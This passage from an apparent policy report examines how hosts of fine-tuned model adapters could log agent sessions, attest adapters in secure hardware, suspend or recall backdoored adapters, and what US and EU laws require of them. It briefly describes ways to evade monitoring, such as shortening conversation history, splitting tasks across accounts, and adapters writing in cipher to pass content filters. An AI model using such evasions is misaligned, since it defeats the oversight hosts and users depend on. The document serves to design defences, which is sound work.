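Some adapters will pass every test at upload and cause trouble later. Goemans and colleagues recommend monitoring AI systems after release, because developers can't predict everything that further training and new harnesses will add to a model. A host is well placed to monitor adapters because every request passes through its servers. However, most of the companies that accept adapters promise not to keep the text.

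### What one session leaves at the host

An agent sends the host its instructions, a description of each tool and the result of every tool call. Grafana Labs sells software that customers attach to their own agents to record this material. According to the company's *Data handling and privacy*, the record includes conversation identifiers, messages, tool definitions, tool calls, tool results, token counts and timing. A host that stored everything it handled could assemble nearly the same record and add the account and the digest of the adapter file.

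The log below is an invented example for a company whose agent pays suppliers. Every request carried the account number 4471 and the adapter name invoice-agent:v3. When the server loaded the adapter file, it recorded the file's digest, which began with 9f2c.

| Time | Tokens | Entry | What it proves | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | 1,910 in | Instruction to pay overdue invoices; definitions of read_file, find_supplier and send_payment | The customer offered the model these tools | That the tools exist and do what their descriptions say |
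| 09:14:05 | 24 out | Tool call: read_file("overdue.csv") | The model wrote this call | That the harness opened a file |
| 09:14:06 | 2,130 in | Tool result: list including "Harlow Paper, £4,180" | The customer's software sent this text | That the invoice is real |
| 09:14:08 | 22 out | Tool call: find_supplier("Harlow Paper") | The model asked for the supplier's details | That the harness looked them up |
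| 09:14:09 | 2,170 in | Tool result: "account ending 5521" | The customer's software supplied this account | That the account belongs to Harlow Paper |
| 09:14:11 | 28 out | Tool call: send_payment("5521", 4180) | The model requested this payment | That a bank received the request |
| 09:16:38 | 2,200 in | Tool result: "ok" | The customer's software reported success | That money moved |
| 09:16:40 | 14 out | Final answer: "Paid Harlow Paper £4,180" | The model told the user it had paid | Anything beyond the "ok" |

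The host can vouch for the tool calls, because its own server produced them and the digest ties them to one adapter file, but not for anything the customer's software sent. The log wouldn't show whether the harness changed the amount before making the payment, or anything else it did without calling the model.

The delay of 2 minutes 27 seconds before the "ok" might mean that a person approved the payment, but a slow bank could cause the same delay. An investigator would need the bank's records to find out whether money moved, and could search them using the time, amount and account in the log.

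A customer's program can also alter the model's earlier tool calls before it sends the conversation back. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, describes a technique that would expose this. Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to its models' reasoning and checks it when the text returns. Google does the same for Gemini 3, including its tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. A provider that hosts open models could sign tool calls the same way without storing them. A valid signature would show that the provider's server wrote the call, but not that anyone carried it out.

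### Three levels of logging

Few hosts would want to keep a log this detailed for every customer. A host could instead keep only the metadata it needs for billing, or run a classifier on each session and keep the text of the sessions it flags. The storage estimates below assume that a session has 35 requests and 90,000 tokens, that metadata takes 200 bytes per request and text 4 bytes per token, and that the classifier flags 1% of sessions.

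| Level | What it detects | Storage per million sessions | Privacy cost | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing metadata | Sudden growth, agent-like patterns of use | 7 GB | Low, but reveals when and how much a customer works | Shows which accounts used the adapter, and when |
| Classification | Known kinds of harmful request or tool call | about 11 GB | A program reads everything; staff may read flagged sessions | Full text of flagged sessions, metadata for the rest |
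| Full transcripts | Also problems that nobody was looking for at the time | 360 GB | High | Full text of every session |

Storage is cheap at all three levels. Even if the host saved every request in full, including the repeated text, a million sessions would take about 6.5 terabytes. The levels differ more in privacy and in what an investigator can find out.

If the host kept only billing metadata, the sample log would show four requests, with 8,410 tokens in and 88 out. The payment wouldn't appear, but the input would still grow with every request, the outputs would be short, and most requests would follow within seconds of the last answer, which is typical of an agent. If the customer had described the adapter as a tool for sorting film reviews, the host would have a reason to ask questions. Long conversations between a person and a chatbot can look similar, though the person usually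 takes longer to reply. Ansari also warns that signals based on the amount of computing will weaken as models become more efficient.

A host could log which experts each request activates in a mixture-of-experts model. Ansari suggests that these logs could distinguish coding from other tasks, such as recalling facts, without anyone keeping the text. None of the vendors in the survey offers such logs to customers, and the activation patterns might not distinguish harmful coding from ordinary coding.

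A classifier can check the actions themselves. One simple rule would compare each payment's destination with the accounts mentioned earlier in the conversation. The payment in the sample log passes because the account ending 5521 came from the supplier search. If a backdoored adapter substituted another account, the rule would flag it. Because each request resends the conversation, the classifier can check everything up to that point from a single request. A customer could evade the check by shortening the history or spreading a task over several accounts with the provider.

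Classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and a classifier catches 60 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The host would then keep the text of about 10,000 harmless sessions and only metadata for the 40 harmful ones the classifier missed.

Full transcripts are most useful when the host learns about a problem late. Suppose it discovers in June that an adapter has had a backdoor since March. It can search three months of sessions for the trigger and tell each affected customer which tool calls to check. If the host had kept only the sessions a classifier flagged, it would probably have few of these, because in March nobody knew what to flag.

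Logging the text of requests seriously intrudes on privacy because an agent's transcript can contain whole files and emails, often about people who have never heard of the host. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Stored text can also end up in court. According to the software company Axoflow, a judge in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve logs it would normally have deleted after 30 days. A later order, which a district judge affirmed in January 2026, required OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data.

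Sometimes the customer has a transcript that the host lacks. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which customers can place between their programs and a model, logs requests and responses by default. After an incident, a cooperative customer could give the host these logs. The host could check that nobody had altered them if it had kept a keyed digest of each request and response. The digests take only 64 bytes per exchange and don't reveal the text. This would make billing metadata much more useful for investigating honest customers' problems, but a customer with something to hide could say that the logs were gone.

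### What hosts keep now

Four of the six hosts compared earlier keep no prompts or outputs by default, so their ordinary records contain little more than billing metadata. Together AI's *Zero data retention* describes this as the default for new organisations, Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* applies it to all open models, and Cloudflare's *Data usage* applies it to standard requests. DeepInfra's *Data privacy* sets out a similar policy. Nebius customers have to turn on zero data retention themselves. Nebius' *Privacy Policy* also allows the company to use prompts and outputs to train small models for speculative decoding, which speeds up serving. Weights & Biases gives no retention terms in its guide to serving adapters.

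| Host | Prompts and outputs | Metadata listed | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Not stored for new organisations | Token counts, model IDs, timestamps | Customers can turn storage on; files uploaded for training or batch jobs stay until the customer deletes them |
| Fireworks AI | Not stored for open models | Token counts are the only example given | Response API keeps text and tool calls for 30 days unless the customer opts out |
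| Cloudflare | Not kept for standard requests | Account and model identifiers, timestamps, sizes, token counts, latency, source, status codes | Features that need storage, including uploaded adapters; legal obligations |
| DeepInfra | Held in memory only | Request ID, cost, sampling settings | May log a small portion of requests for debugging or security |
| Nebius | Kept unless the customer opts out | User identifiers, IP addresses, performance figures | Zero data retention at the customer's choice |

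The Fireworks AI exception is its Response API, which stores the customer's prompts, the model's answers and the tools the model called. By default, an agent built on it leaves a month of fairly complete transcripts. A customer can turn this storage off with one setting. Administrators of business accounts can also block any request that would store content, according to another version of the Fireworks AI page. Because a customer planning misuse can turn storage off, the default is more likely to preserve evidence of accidents than of deliberate misuse.

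Only Together AI and Cloudflare explicitly list model identifiers among the metadata they may keep. Those records help control adapters only if the identifier can be traced to a particular adapter file, not just to the base model. A host could add the file's digest to each record without keeping any more of the customer's text.

A host that promises zero data retention can still classify text while it is in memory, but keeping flagged sessions could break that promise. Together AI's terms leave little room for keeping them. DeepInfra's security exception might allow it, at least for a small portion of requests. Cloudflare may analyse or retain content to meet its legal obligations, so a new law could change what it keeps even if its general policy stays the same.

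Vendors of proprietary models make zero data retention harder to get. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* requires customers to give a legitimate reason, which the company reviews before deciding. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* warns that the setting may be unavailable with some advanced AI features. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. An adapter host could borrow from these approaches by keeping zero data retention as the default and requiring, say, 30 days of transcripts only for adapters that its tests flag.

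### Controls that an adapter can't remove

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms, with six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Fifteen have commercial technology in production, including token accounting, authenticated accounts, rate limits and suspension. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, large vendors that mainly sell access to proprietary models. The smaller companies that host adapters clearly have some of these controls, but the evidence doesn't show that they have all of them.

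Technology already in production can still fail against a determined opponent. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, three against a state-level user, and none against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure.

Fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, such as trained refusals, because it changes the weights that produce them. Controls outside the model remain unless the person who trained the adapter also controls the system that runs them. Customers who upload agentic adapters usually control the harness, so they could remove a rule there that payments need approval. A host can therefore rely only on controls that run on its own servers, such as a separate content filter, a rate limit or a suspension.

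Some of those controls are also easier to evade than others. An adapter that writes in a cipher, as some did in Egler and colleagues' tests, might get past a content filter because the filter relies on the text's meaning, but a rate limit would still apply.

### Adapters that the host can't read

A host can see much less of what an adapter does if it runs in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware isolation that keeps the machine's operator from reading what runs inside it. Customers have ordinary reasons to want this. An adapter may hold the results of valuable training, and shared servers carry a risk that one customer's prompts will leak to another (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, *LLMs in Cloud*, 2026).

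Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built such a service for an adapter owner and a client who sends prompts, so that neither has to reveal their secrets to the other or to the cloud company that runs the machine. The service relies on attestation, in which the processor signs a report on the software that the machine has started. It works as follows:

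1. The machine starts from a fixed software image, and the hardware records measurements of it.
2. The adapter owner and the client each connect and send a random number. The machine returns a signed report that covers the measurements, this number and the encryption key of the connection.
3. Each compares the measurements with those of the software they have approved. If they match, the owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client sends the prompt.
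4. The software decrypts the adapter inside the protected area, checks its digest and structure, applies it to the base model and returns the answer over the client's connection.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report, and including the connection's key prevents an impostor from passing on a genuine report from another machine. When the team changed the program but kept its old name, the measurements no longer matched, and the key and the prompt stayed with their owners.

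The team also tested whether the model used the same files that had been checked. They replaced the base model's weights just after the check. All 180 outputs changed when the software reopened the file from disk, but none changed when it used the in-memory copy it had already checked. To confirm that the adapter was active, they compared answers with and without it, and all 144 pairs differed.

Attestation could prove that an approved adapter ran, provided that the approved software accepts only that adapter and the hardware is sound. It can't prove that the adapter is harmless, so somebody would still have to test it, perhaps with a program inside the protected area that released only the scores. The host could then require a passing score and proof that the adapter in service had the same digest as the one tested, without seeing the weights.

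The protected service took only 0.94% longer than running the model directly in the same environment, so this figure excludes any slowdown from the environment itself. The test used one fixed adapter on a model with 0.6 billion weights, running on a CPU instead of a GPU. The cloud machine's security status was out of date, so it failed the team's strict policy and passed only a looser one. Li and colleagues leave the case of several owners' adapters sharing one base model to future work. A shared server would need to prove which adapter it used for each request, as well as which software it had started.

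This kind of attestation isn't widely available either. Ansari found that Google and Amazon offer protected machines and that NVIDIA's recent GPUs support the technique, but none of the four vendors offered it through its inference API. The survey estimates that such attestation is two or three years from deployment and that certificates for individual outputs are five to ten years away.

A host can stop serving an adapter that it can't read. The design by Li, Ma and Yan doesn't try to prevent denial of service, so the operator can slow the connection or stop the machine at any time. Private serving therefore interferes with screening and content logs much more than with withdrawal. The host would have to decide whether to withdraw an adapter based on other evidence, such as a complaint from a victim or a sudden rise in traffic.

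### Limiting, suspending and recalling

When a host suspects an adapter, it can start with the mildest response and move to stronger ones as the evidence grows. According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy follows a similar order, from limiting a customer's requests to suspending and finally terminating access.

A rate limit is the easiest restriction to reverse. Weights & Biases already allows each user of its reinforcement-learning service at most 2,000 simultaneous requests and returns an error beyond that. It also caps spending, starting at $100 a month for free accounts. At the price assumed earlier, $0.50 per million tokens, $100 would still pay for about 2,000 agent runs of 100,000 tokens each, so a suspicious adapter would need a much lower limit. The host should apply that limit to the adapter alone, so that the customer's other work can continue. At one request a minute, a 35-request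 run would take over half an hour, which gives staff time to investigate. But the agent in the sample log requested its payment on the third request, which would still arrive within three minutes. A rate limit is more useful against harms that grow with volume, such as mass phishing.

Suspending the adapter stops it completely while the base model keeps running. NVIDIA's serving software has separate commands for loading and unloading a single adapter. But some services, such as the one Weights & Biases runs, load an adapter when a request names it, so the next request would reload an adapter that had only been unloaded. The host should first block the adapter's identifier, then unload the adapter from every server, and keep the file where the servers can't fetch it but investigators can still examine it. If the adapter has been merged into the base model, the host has to stop the whole deployment.

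A suspension can interrupt an agent halfway through a task, for example after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment. If the fault is minor, the host could let current runs finish and refuse new ones. Either way, the host should return a clear error for any request it refuses. If it switched to the base model without saying so, the agent would carry on with different behaviour and the customer might not notice.

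Suspending the account is much more drastic. At Fireworks AI, all of a customer's deployments, models and keys belong to one account, so a suspension could shut down products that have nothing to do with the adapter. Suspension makes sense when the customer has re-uploaded the same adapter under a new name or there is good evidence of intent.

Next, the host should look for other copies. It can search its storage for files with the same SHA-256 digest, which takes almost no time if it recorded the digests at upload. This will find customers who took the same file from a public repository, but not a customer who has rewritten the matrices to change the digest. To catch those copies, the host could multiply the same few random vectors by each adapter's A and then by its B, and store the results. Two adapters with the same product BA give the same results apart from rounding, and a lightly retrained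 copy would probably give similar ones. The host should review near matches before suspending anyone, since two honest customers may have started from the same public adapter.

Finally, the host has to tell the uploader and everyone using a copy what went wrong and when they used the adapter. It also has to send the digest to the repository that published the adapter and to other hosts so that they can check their own storage, and the law may require a report to the authorities. With metadata, the host can give each customer dates and request counts. It can list the tool calls to check only if it has transcripts, so customers with zero data retention have to search their own logs. If the host suspects deliberate misuse, it may want to preserve its evidence before it warns the uploader.

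Withdrawal works best when the people using the adapter also want it withdrawn. Suppose 40 companies use a public adapter to pay invoices, and one discovers that it sometimes pays the same invoice twice. The host can find all 40 by the adapter's digest, suspend it within minutes and offer an earlier version without the fault. If each company ran its own copy, some would miss the warning and keep making double payments for weeks. After a suspension, the companies would still have to recover the money already paid, and anyone who wanted an adapter for its harmful behaviour could keep the file and try to run it elsewhere.

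## Customer identity and the legal duties of hosts

A host that withdraws a harmful adapter needs to know who uploaded it, or the same person can open a new account and upload it again. An email address and a payment card may not be enough to identify that person. Governments have considered requiring stronger identity checks, but mostly at companies that rent out computing power on a large scale. Rules designed for those companies may work poorly for a host with thousands of small customers.

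### Four roles for compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that governments should enlist compute providers, the companies that supply machines for training and running AI, to help enforce AI rules. Airlines already verify passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks keep records and stop suspicious payments. Compute providers would take on four similar roles:

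- **Securers** protect models, training data and trade secrets from theft.
- **Record keepers** store basic information about who uses how much computing power.
- **Verifiers** check customers' identities and whether their use matches what they have declared.
- **Enforcers** limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

The argument depends on how much computing it takes to train a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable existing models. Such training takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, which few companies can supply. A customer would struggle to hide that much computing, even if it could hide its name. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the scheme only to the few customers whose computing exceeds a threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

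Customers of adapter hosts are far below that threshold. If a model uses 10 billion weights at a time and performs two operations per weight for each token, an agent run of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. One such run could be enough to steal a company's files, but it would take 50 billion of them to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Heim and colleagues also exclude services that offer ready-configured models from their definition of a compute provider, though they add that the four roles could still help governments that wanted to regulate such services. Adapter hosts fall between compute providers and these services because the customer supplies some of the weights and the host supplies the base model and serving software.

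### The same roles at an adapter host

A host's security mainly protects customers' adapters, prompts and tool results. Its base models are already public, unlike a frontier model that a thief could misuse or sell. If hosts began to hold back dangerous adapters, they would also have to protect the withdrawn files, which would be worth stealing.

Record keeping is easier to apply to adapter hosts. Heim and colleagues found that compute providers already collect names, billing details, IP addresses and hours of hardware use. Governments can use these records to track changes in AI development, link an account to a real person or company, and investigate incidents. Hours of hardware use reveal little about an adapter on a shared GPU, so a host would instead need to link customer identities to adapter digests.

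Adapter hosts have an advantage in verification over companies that rent out machines, because they usually have the adapter file and can run behavioural tests that rental companies can't. Rental companies can often tell large-scale training from inference by looking at power use and network traffic. In one experiment, a classifier was 95% accurate at telling apart programs with ten different model architectures, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator. They also say that rental companies can't currently verify which model a customer is running without looking at confidential code or data.

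Checking identities is harder for a host because it has more customers. For high-risk customers, Heim and colleagues recommend copying banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. If a thorough but much simpler check took four hours, checking 20 frontier developers would take 80 hours, while checking 10,000 adapter customers would take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people.

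An adapter host can also enforce rules more precisely than a compute provider. Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for compute providers to block an account, but not yet possible to block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. An adapter host can do both. However, its refusals are much easier to get around. The owner of a refused adapter needs only one other host that will accept it, whereas Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer splitting up a next-generation training run to stay below the threshold would need more than ten large providers.

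### Privacy and cost

Record keeping and verification could expose customers' secrets and give governments a new way to monitor people. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would cover a small number of large companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly protect individuals. They propose that providers rely on technical metadata where possible and report to the government only with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In the longer term, trusted execution environments might let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

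The reply about large companies doesn't help adapter hosts much, because some of their customers are individuals and agents' transcripts often contain other people's personal data. Relying on metadata is a better answer, but metadata that names a person is still personal data. Sending it to a foreign government can raise further legal problems. The EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States.

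Compliance costs could also drive out smaller companies and leave the market to the largest cloud providers. Heim and colleagues suggest keeping these costs down with shared technical standards and open-source tools, and point out that most customers would fall below the threshold.

A host could follow the same principle with a different threshold. Heim and colleagues mention that regulators might replace computing power with two features of deployed systems, access to the outside world and the ability to act with little supervision. Both describe agents better than a count of operations does. If the host asked for proof of identity only from the owners of the 155 adapters flagged in the earlier example, checks of four hours each would take 620 hours instead of 40,000. The host would still miss anyone whose adapter had passed the tests, so it might ask every customer for basic details and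 verify them only if an adapter is flagged.

### The US know-your-customer proposal

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer rules for companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which includes rented processing, storage and networks. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to new ones.

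Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme. At a minimum, the provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would also collect details of beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It would not have to verify the identities of Americans, including any who uploaded harmful adapters.

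It is unclear whether the rule would cover adapter hosts. It applies to services on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". In shared serving, the customer supplies only numerical weights and the host supplies all the software, which suggests that the host falls outside the definition. But the Department wanted the definition read broadly and said it would cover content delivery networks and proxy services, whose customers don't install operating systems either. A host could also argue that it isn't reselling the cloud machines it rents, because it sells a model's answers and not access to the hardware.

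Another part of the proposal would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so training an adapter would count. The duty to report would also depend on technical conditions the Department had yet to set. If those conditions were based on the computing power used to train the whole model, an adapter for a very large base model might qualify. A host that only served finished adapters would have no training to report.

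Companies had raised objections in response to an earlier request for comments, which drew 21 replies. Most of those who discussed costs expected them to be substantial, and some thought skilled attackers would get around identity checks anyway. Others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The Department responded to the complaints about cost by letting each provider design a programme to suit its size and risks. It also offered exemptions to providers with good security practices and dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers. These changes would make compliance cheaper, but they don't resolve the doubt about whether the checks would stop a determined attacker.

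AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the proposal, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rest mainly on a separate order from January 2021. Both orders draw on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover American customers, as Heim and colleagues point out.

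Narrower identity requirements have appeared in export controls instead. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the US government applying know-your-customer terms country by country and deal by deal. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the conditions for licences to export certain chips to China. Under the revision, the company receiving the chips must have rigorous procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

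A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI processor, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

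A single adapter customer would never use that much computing power, but the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, so a host with many Chinese customers might have to find out who ultimately owns them. Shared serving makes the total harder to calculate, because a single batch may contain requests from both a Chinese company and a Brazilian one. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of calculating the total to be important issues. Because the rule concerns where a customer is based, it gives hosts no reason to examine what an adapter does.

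The same rule abolished the export-control category for AI model weights, which was part of a January 2025 regulation that the government had decided not to enforce.

### Adapter owners under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test the models for dangers and report serious incidents.

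Anyone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's indicative test, published in guidelines in July 2025, is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

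Llama 3 8B makes a useful example because Meta has said that it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and one-third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Surge AI used 64 high-end processors for its office-work adapter. If each of them managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the group would need about 108 days of continuous work to cross the threshold. The voice-assistant adapter that took 47 minutes on a gaming card used less than 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, several hundred thousand times too few.

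The fallback threshold is much easier to reach. It is one-third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², which the same 64 processors could do in about 15 days. A long reinforcement-learning project could make its owner a provider if the original developer had kept its computing figures secret and nobody could estimate them. This should be rare, since people who modify well-known open models can usually estimate those figures reasonably well from the model's size and published training data.

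The Commission's test doesn't measure what an adapter can do. An adapter that turns a weak model into a capable agent after a day of training stays below the threshold, while a poorly run three-month project could exceed it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could give more weight to a change in capability.

Even above the threshold, the duties would normally fall on the customer, who made the adapter or had it made. A host that only runs the file hasn't modified the model. If a company such as Together AI does the training on a customer's instructions and the customer releases the result under its own name, the phrase "has it developed" still applies to the customer.

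Under the Act, somebody can also take on a provider's duties by changing the purpose of a complete AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by making a general assistant rank job applicants. This applies regardless of the computing power used. The rule could cover many agents built on adapters, but that depends on what the customer uses the agent for, which a host may not know.

### Notices and monitoring under the Digital Services Act

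The EU's Digital Services Act, Regulation 2022/2065, defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. An uploaded adapter seems to fit this definition, and the Act's preamble gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. It is less clear whether the model's answers fit, because the host's own machines generate them. The Act applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, including an American host.

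A hosting service must let anyone report illegal content electronically. The report has to explain why the content is illegal and where to find it. If a careful host could tell from the report that the content is illegal without detailed legal study, the host is treated as knowing about it and must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. The host must also tell the police or courts if it suspects a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety.

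These duties would rarely make a host remove a dangerous agentic adapter. Making a model better at using tools isn't illegal, so a host would have to reply to a report that an adapter was too capable, but wouldn't have to remove the adapter. An outsider also can't easily report a private adapter, because only its owner can see it. Reports are more likely to work for adapters in a public catalogue such as Fireworks AI's. Such a catalogue may also make the host an "online platform", which has to offer a complaints procedure unless it is a small company.

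The Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A national law that required hosts to test every uploaded adapter for illegal uses would probably conflict with this. But in a 2019 case about a defamatory Facebook post, the EU Court of Justice held that a national court could order a host to remove identical copies and some equivalent ones. By analogy, a court might be able to issue a narrower order that requires a host to search for one banned adapter by its digest. The EU could also require wider testing through a new regulation, which would still have to respect the fundamental rights to privacy and to conduct a business.

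Hosts may still screen adapters voluntarily. Under the Act, they do not lose their exemption from liability merely because they searched for illegal content in good faith. If they find any, they must deal with it.

Voluntary screening brings its own duties. Hosts must describe in their terms any restrictions on what customers may upload, including the tools and automated decisions they use to enforce them. When they remove something, they must tell the customer why and whether they used automated means. A host that screened adapters for EU customers therefore couldn't keep the whole process secret, though it could probably describe a behavioural test without publishing the tasks.

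### Frontier-AI laws and bills in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. An adapter owner who started from someone else's open model would have to exceed that threshold with their own training to be covered, which would take more than a century on Surge AI's 64 processors.

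*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
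- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

All three target companies that develop frontier models, and none of the main provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe imposes a duty on a company that only runs someone else's model. However, if a regulator blocked an open model after its release, it would probably expect hosts to stop serving it, with or without adapters. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft could also affect adapter owners if the final definition of a developer included people who modify models.

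Goemans and colleagues list governing cloud services as one way to deal with capabilities that fine-tuning adds after a model's release. The three bills could also cover these capabilities by extending their evaluations to modified models above some level of capability. This would give hosts a reason to run the tests described earlier.

Congress may not act soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

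Some older US laws apply to hosts. Sanctions forbid American companies from serving listed people and organisations, so a host needs to at least check customers' names against the lists. Online services must also report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it.

### Duties as of December 2026

| Duty | In force | Proposed | Absent |
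|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | No general duty; US sanctions and chip-export rules make some checks necessary | US proposal of 2024 to verify foreign customers of infrastructure providers | A duty to verify everyone who uploads an adapter |
| Keep records | EU model providers must document their models, including modifications above the computing threshold | The 2024 proposal would require identity and payment records | A duty to record which adapter file served which request |
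| Test adapters | EU providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them; a host that only serves adapters has no such duty | Evaluations of advanced models under the three US bills | A duty on hosts to test adapters for agentic skill or hidden behaviour |
| Report incidents | EU hosts must report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety; US services must report known child sexual abuse material; state laws cover frontier developers | A House bill would require reports from developers of advanced AI | A duty to warn authorities or other hosts about a harmful adapter |
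| Refuse service | US sanctions; EU hosts risk liability if they leave up content they know is illegal | The 2024 proposal would let the government restrict foreign accounts; the three bills would let it block dangerous models | A duty to refuse an adapter because it failed a safety test |

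## Running the adapter elsewhere

Refusing an adapter that fails a safety test may not stop its owner from using it. The owner can take the file to a host that doesn't screen, or run it with the public base model on a rented or purchased GPU. How many people would do this depends on the cost, the skill required and how much they want that particular adapter.

### Memory and hardware

A model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed. A model with N weights of b bits each takes up N × b / 8 bytes. People who run models themselves often compress the weights to 4 bits each, which reduces the model's quality somewhat. A model with 8 billion weights then needs 4 gigabytes, one with 70 billion needs 35, and one with a trillion needs 500.

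An agent also needs memory for the KV cache. For Llama 3 8B, an 80,000-token conversation takes about 10.5 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the compressed model. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers instead of 32, so the same conversation takes about 26 gigabytes. The prices in the table are the rental company Massed Compute's rates for October 2026, as listed in its guide *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026).

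| Weights in the model | Memory at 4 bits | With an 80,000-token conversation | Rented hardware that fits | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | about 14.5 GB | one L40S (48 GB) | $0.97 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | about 61 GB | one A100 or H100 (80 GB) | $1.35 or $2.73 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | depends on the model's design | eight A100s or H100s (640 GB) | $10.80 or $21.84 |

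The base model for Surge AI's office-work adapter has 122 billion weights, which take up 61 gigabytes at 4 bits each. They fit on one 96-gigabyte card, leaving 35 gigabytes for the adapter and the conversation. Massed Compute rents such a card for $2.19 an hour.

These rates are close to the market. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for an H100 in mid-October. Renters can pay much less on Vast.ai, a marketplace where people rent out their own machines. In November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed 96-gigabyte cards there from $0.80 an hour. The newest chips cost far more, with NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), but running a single agent doesn't require one.

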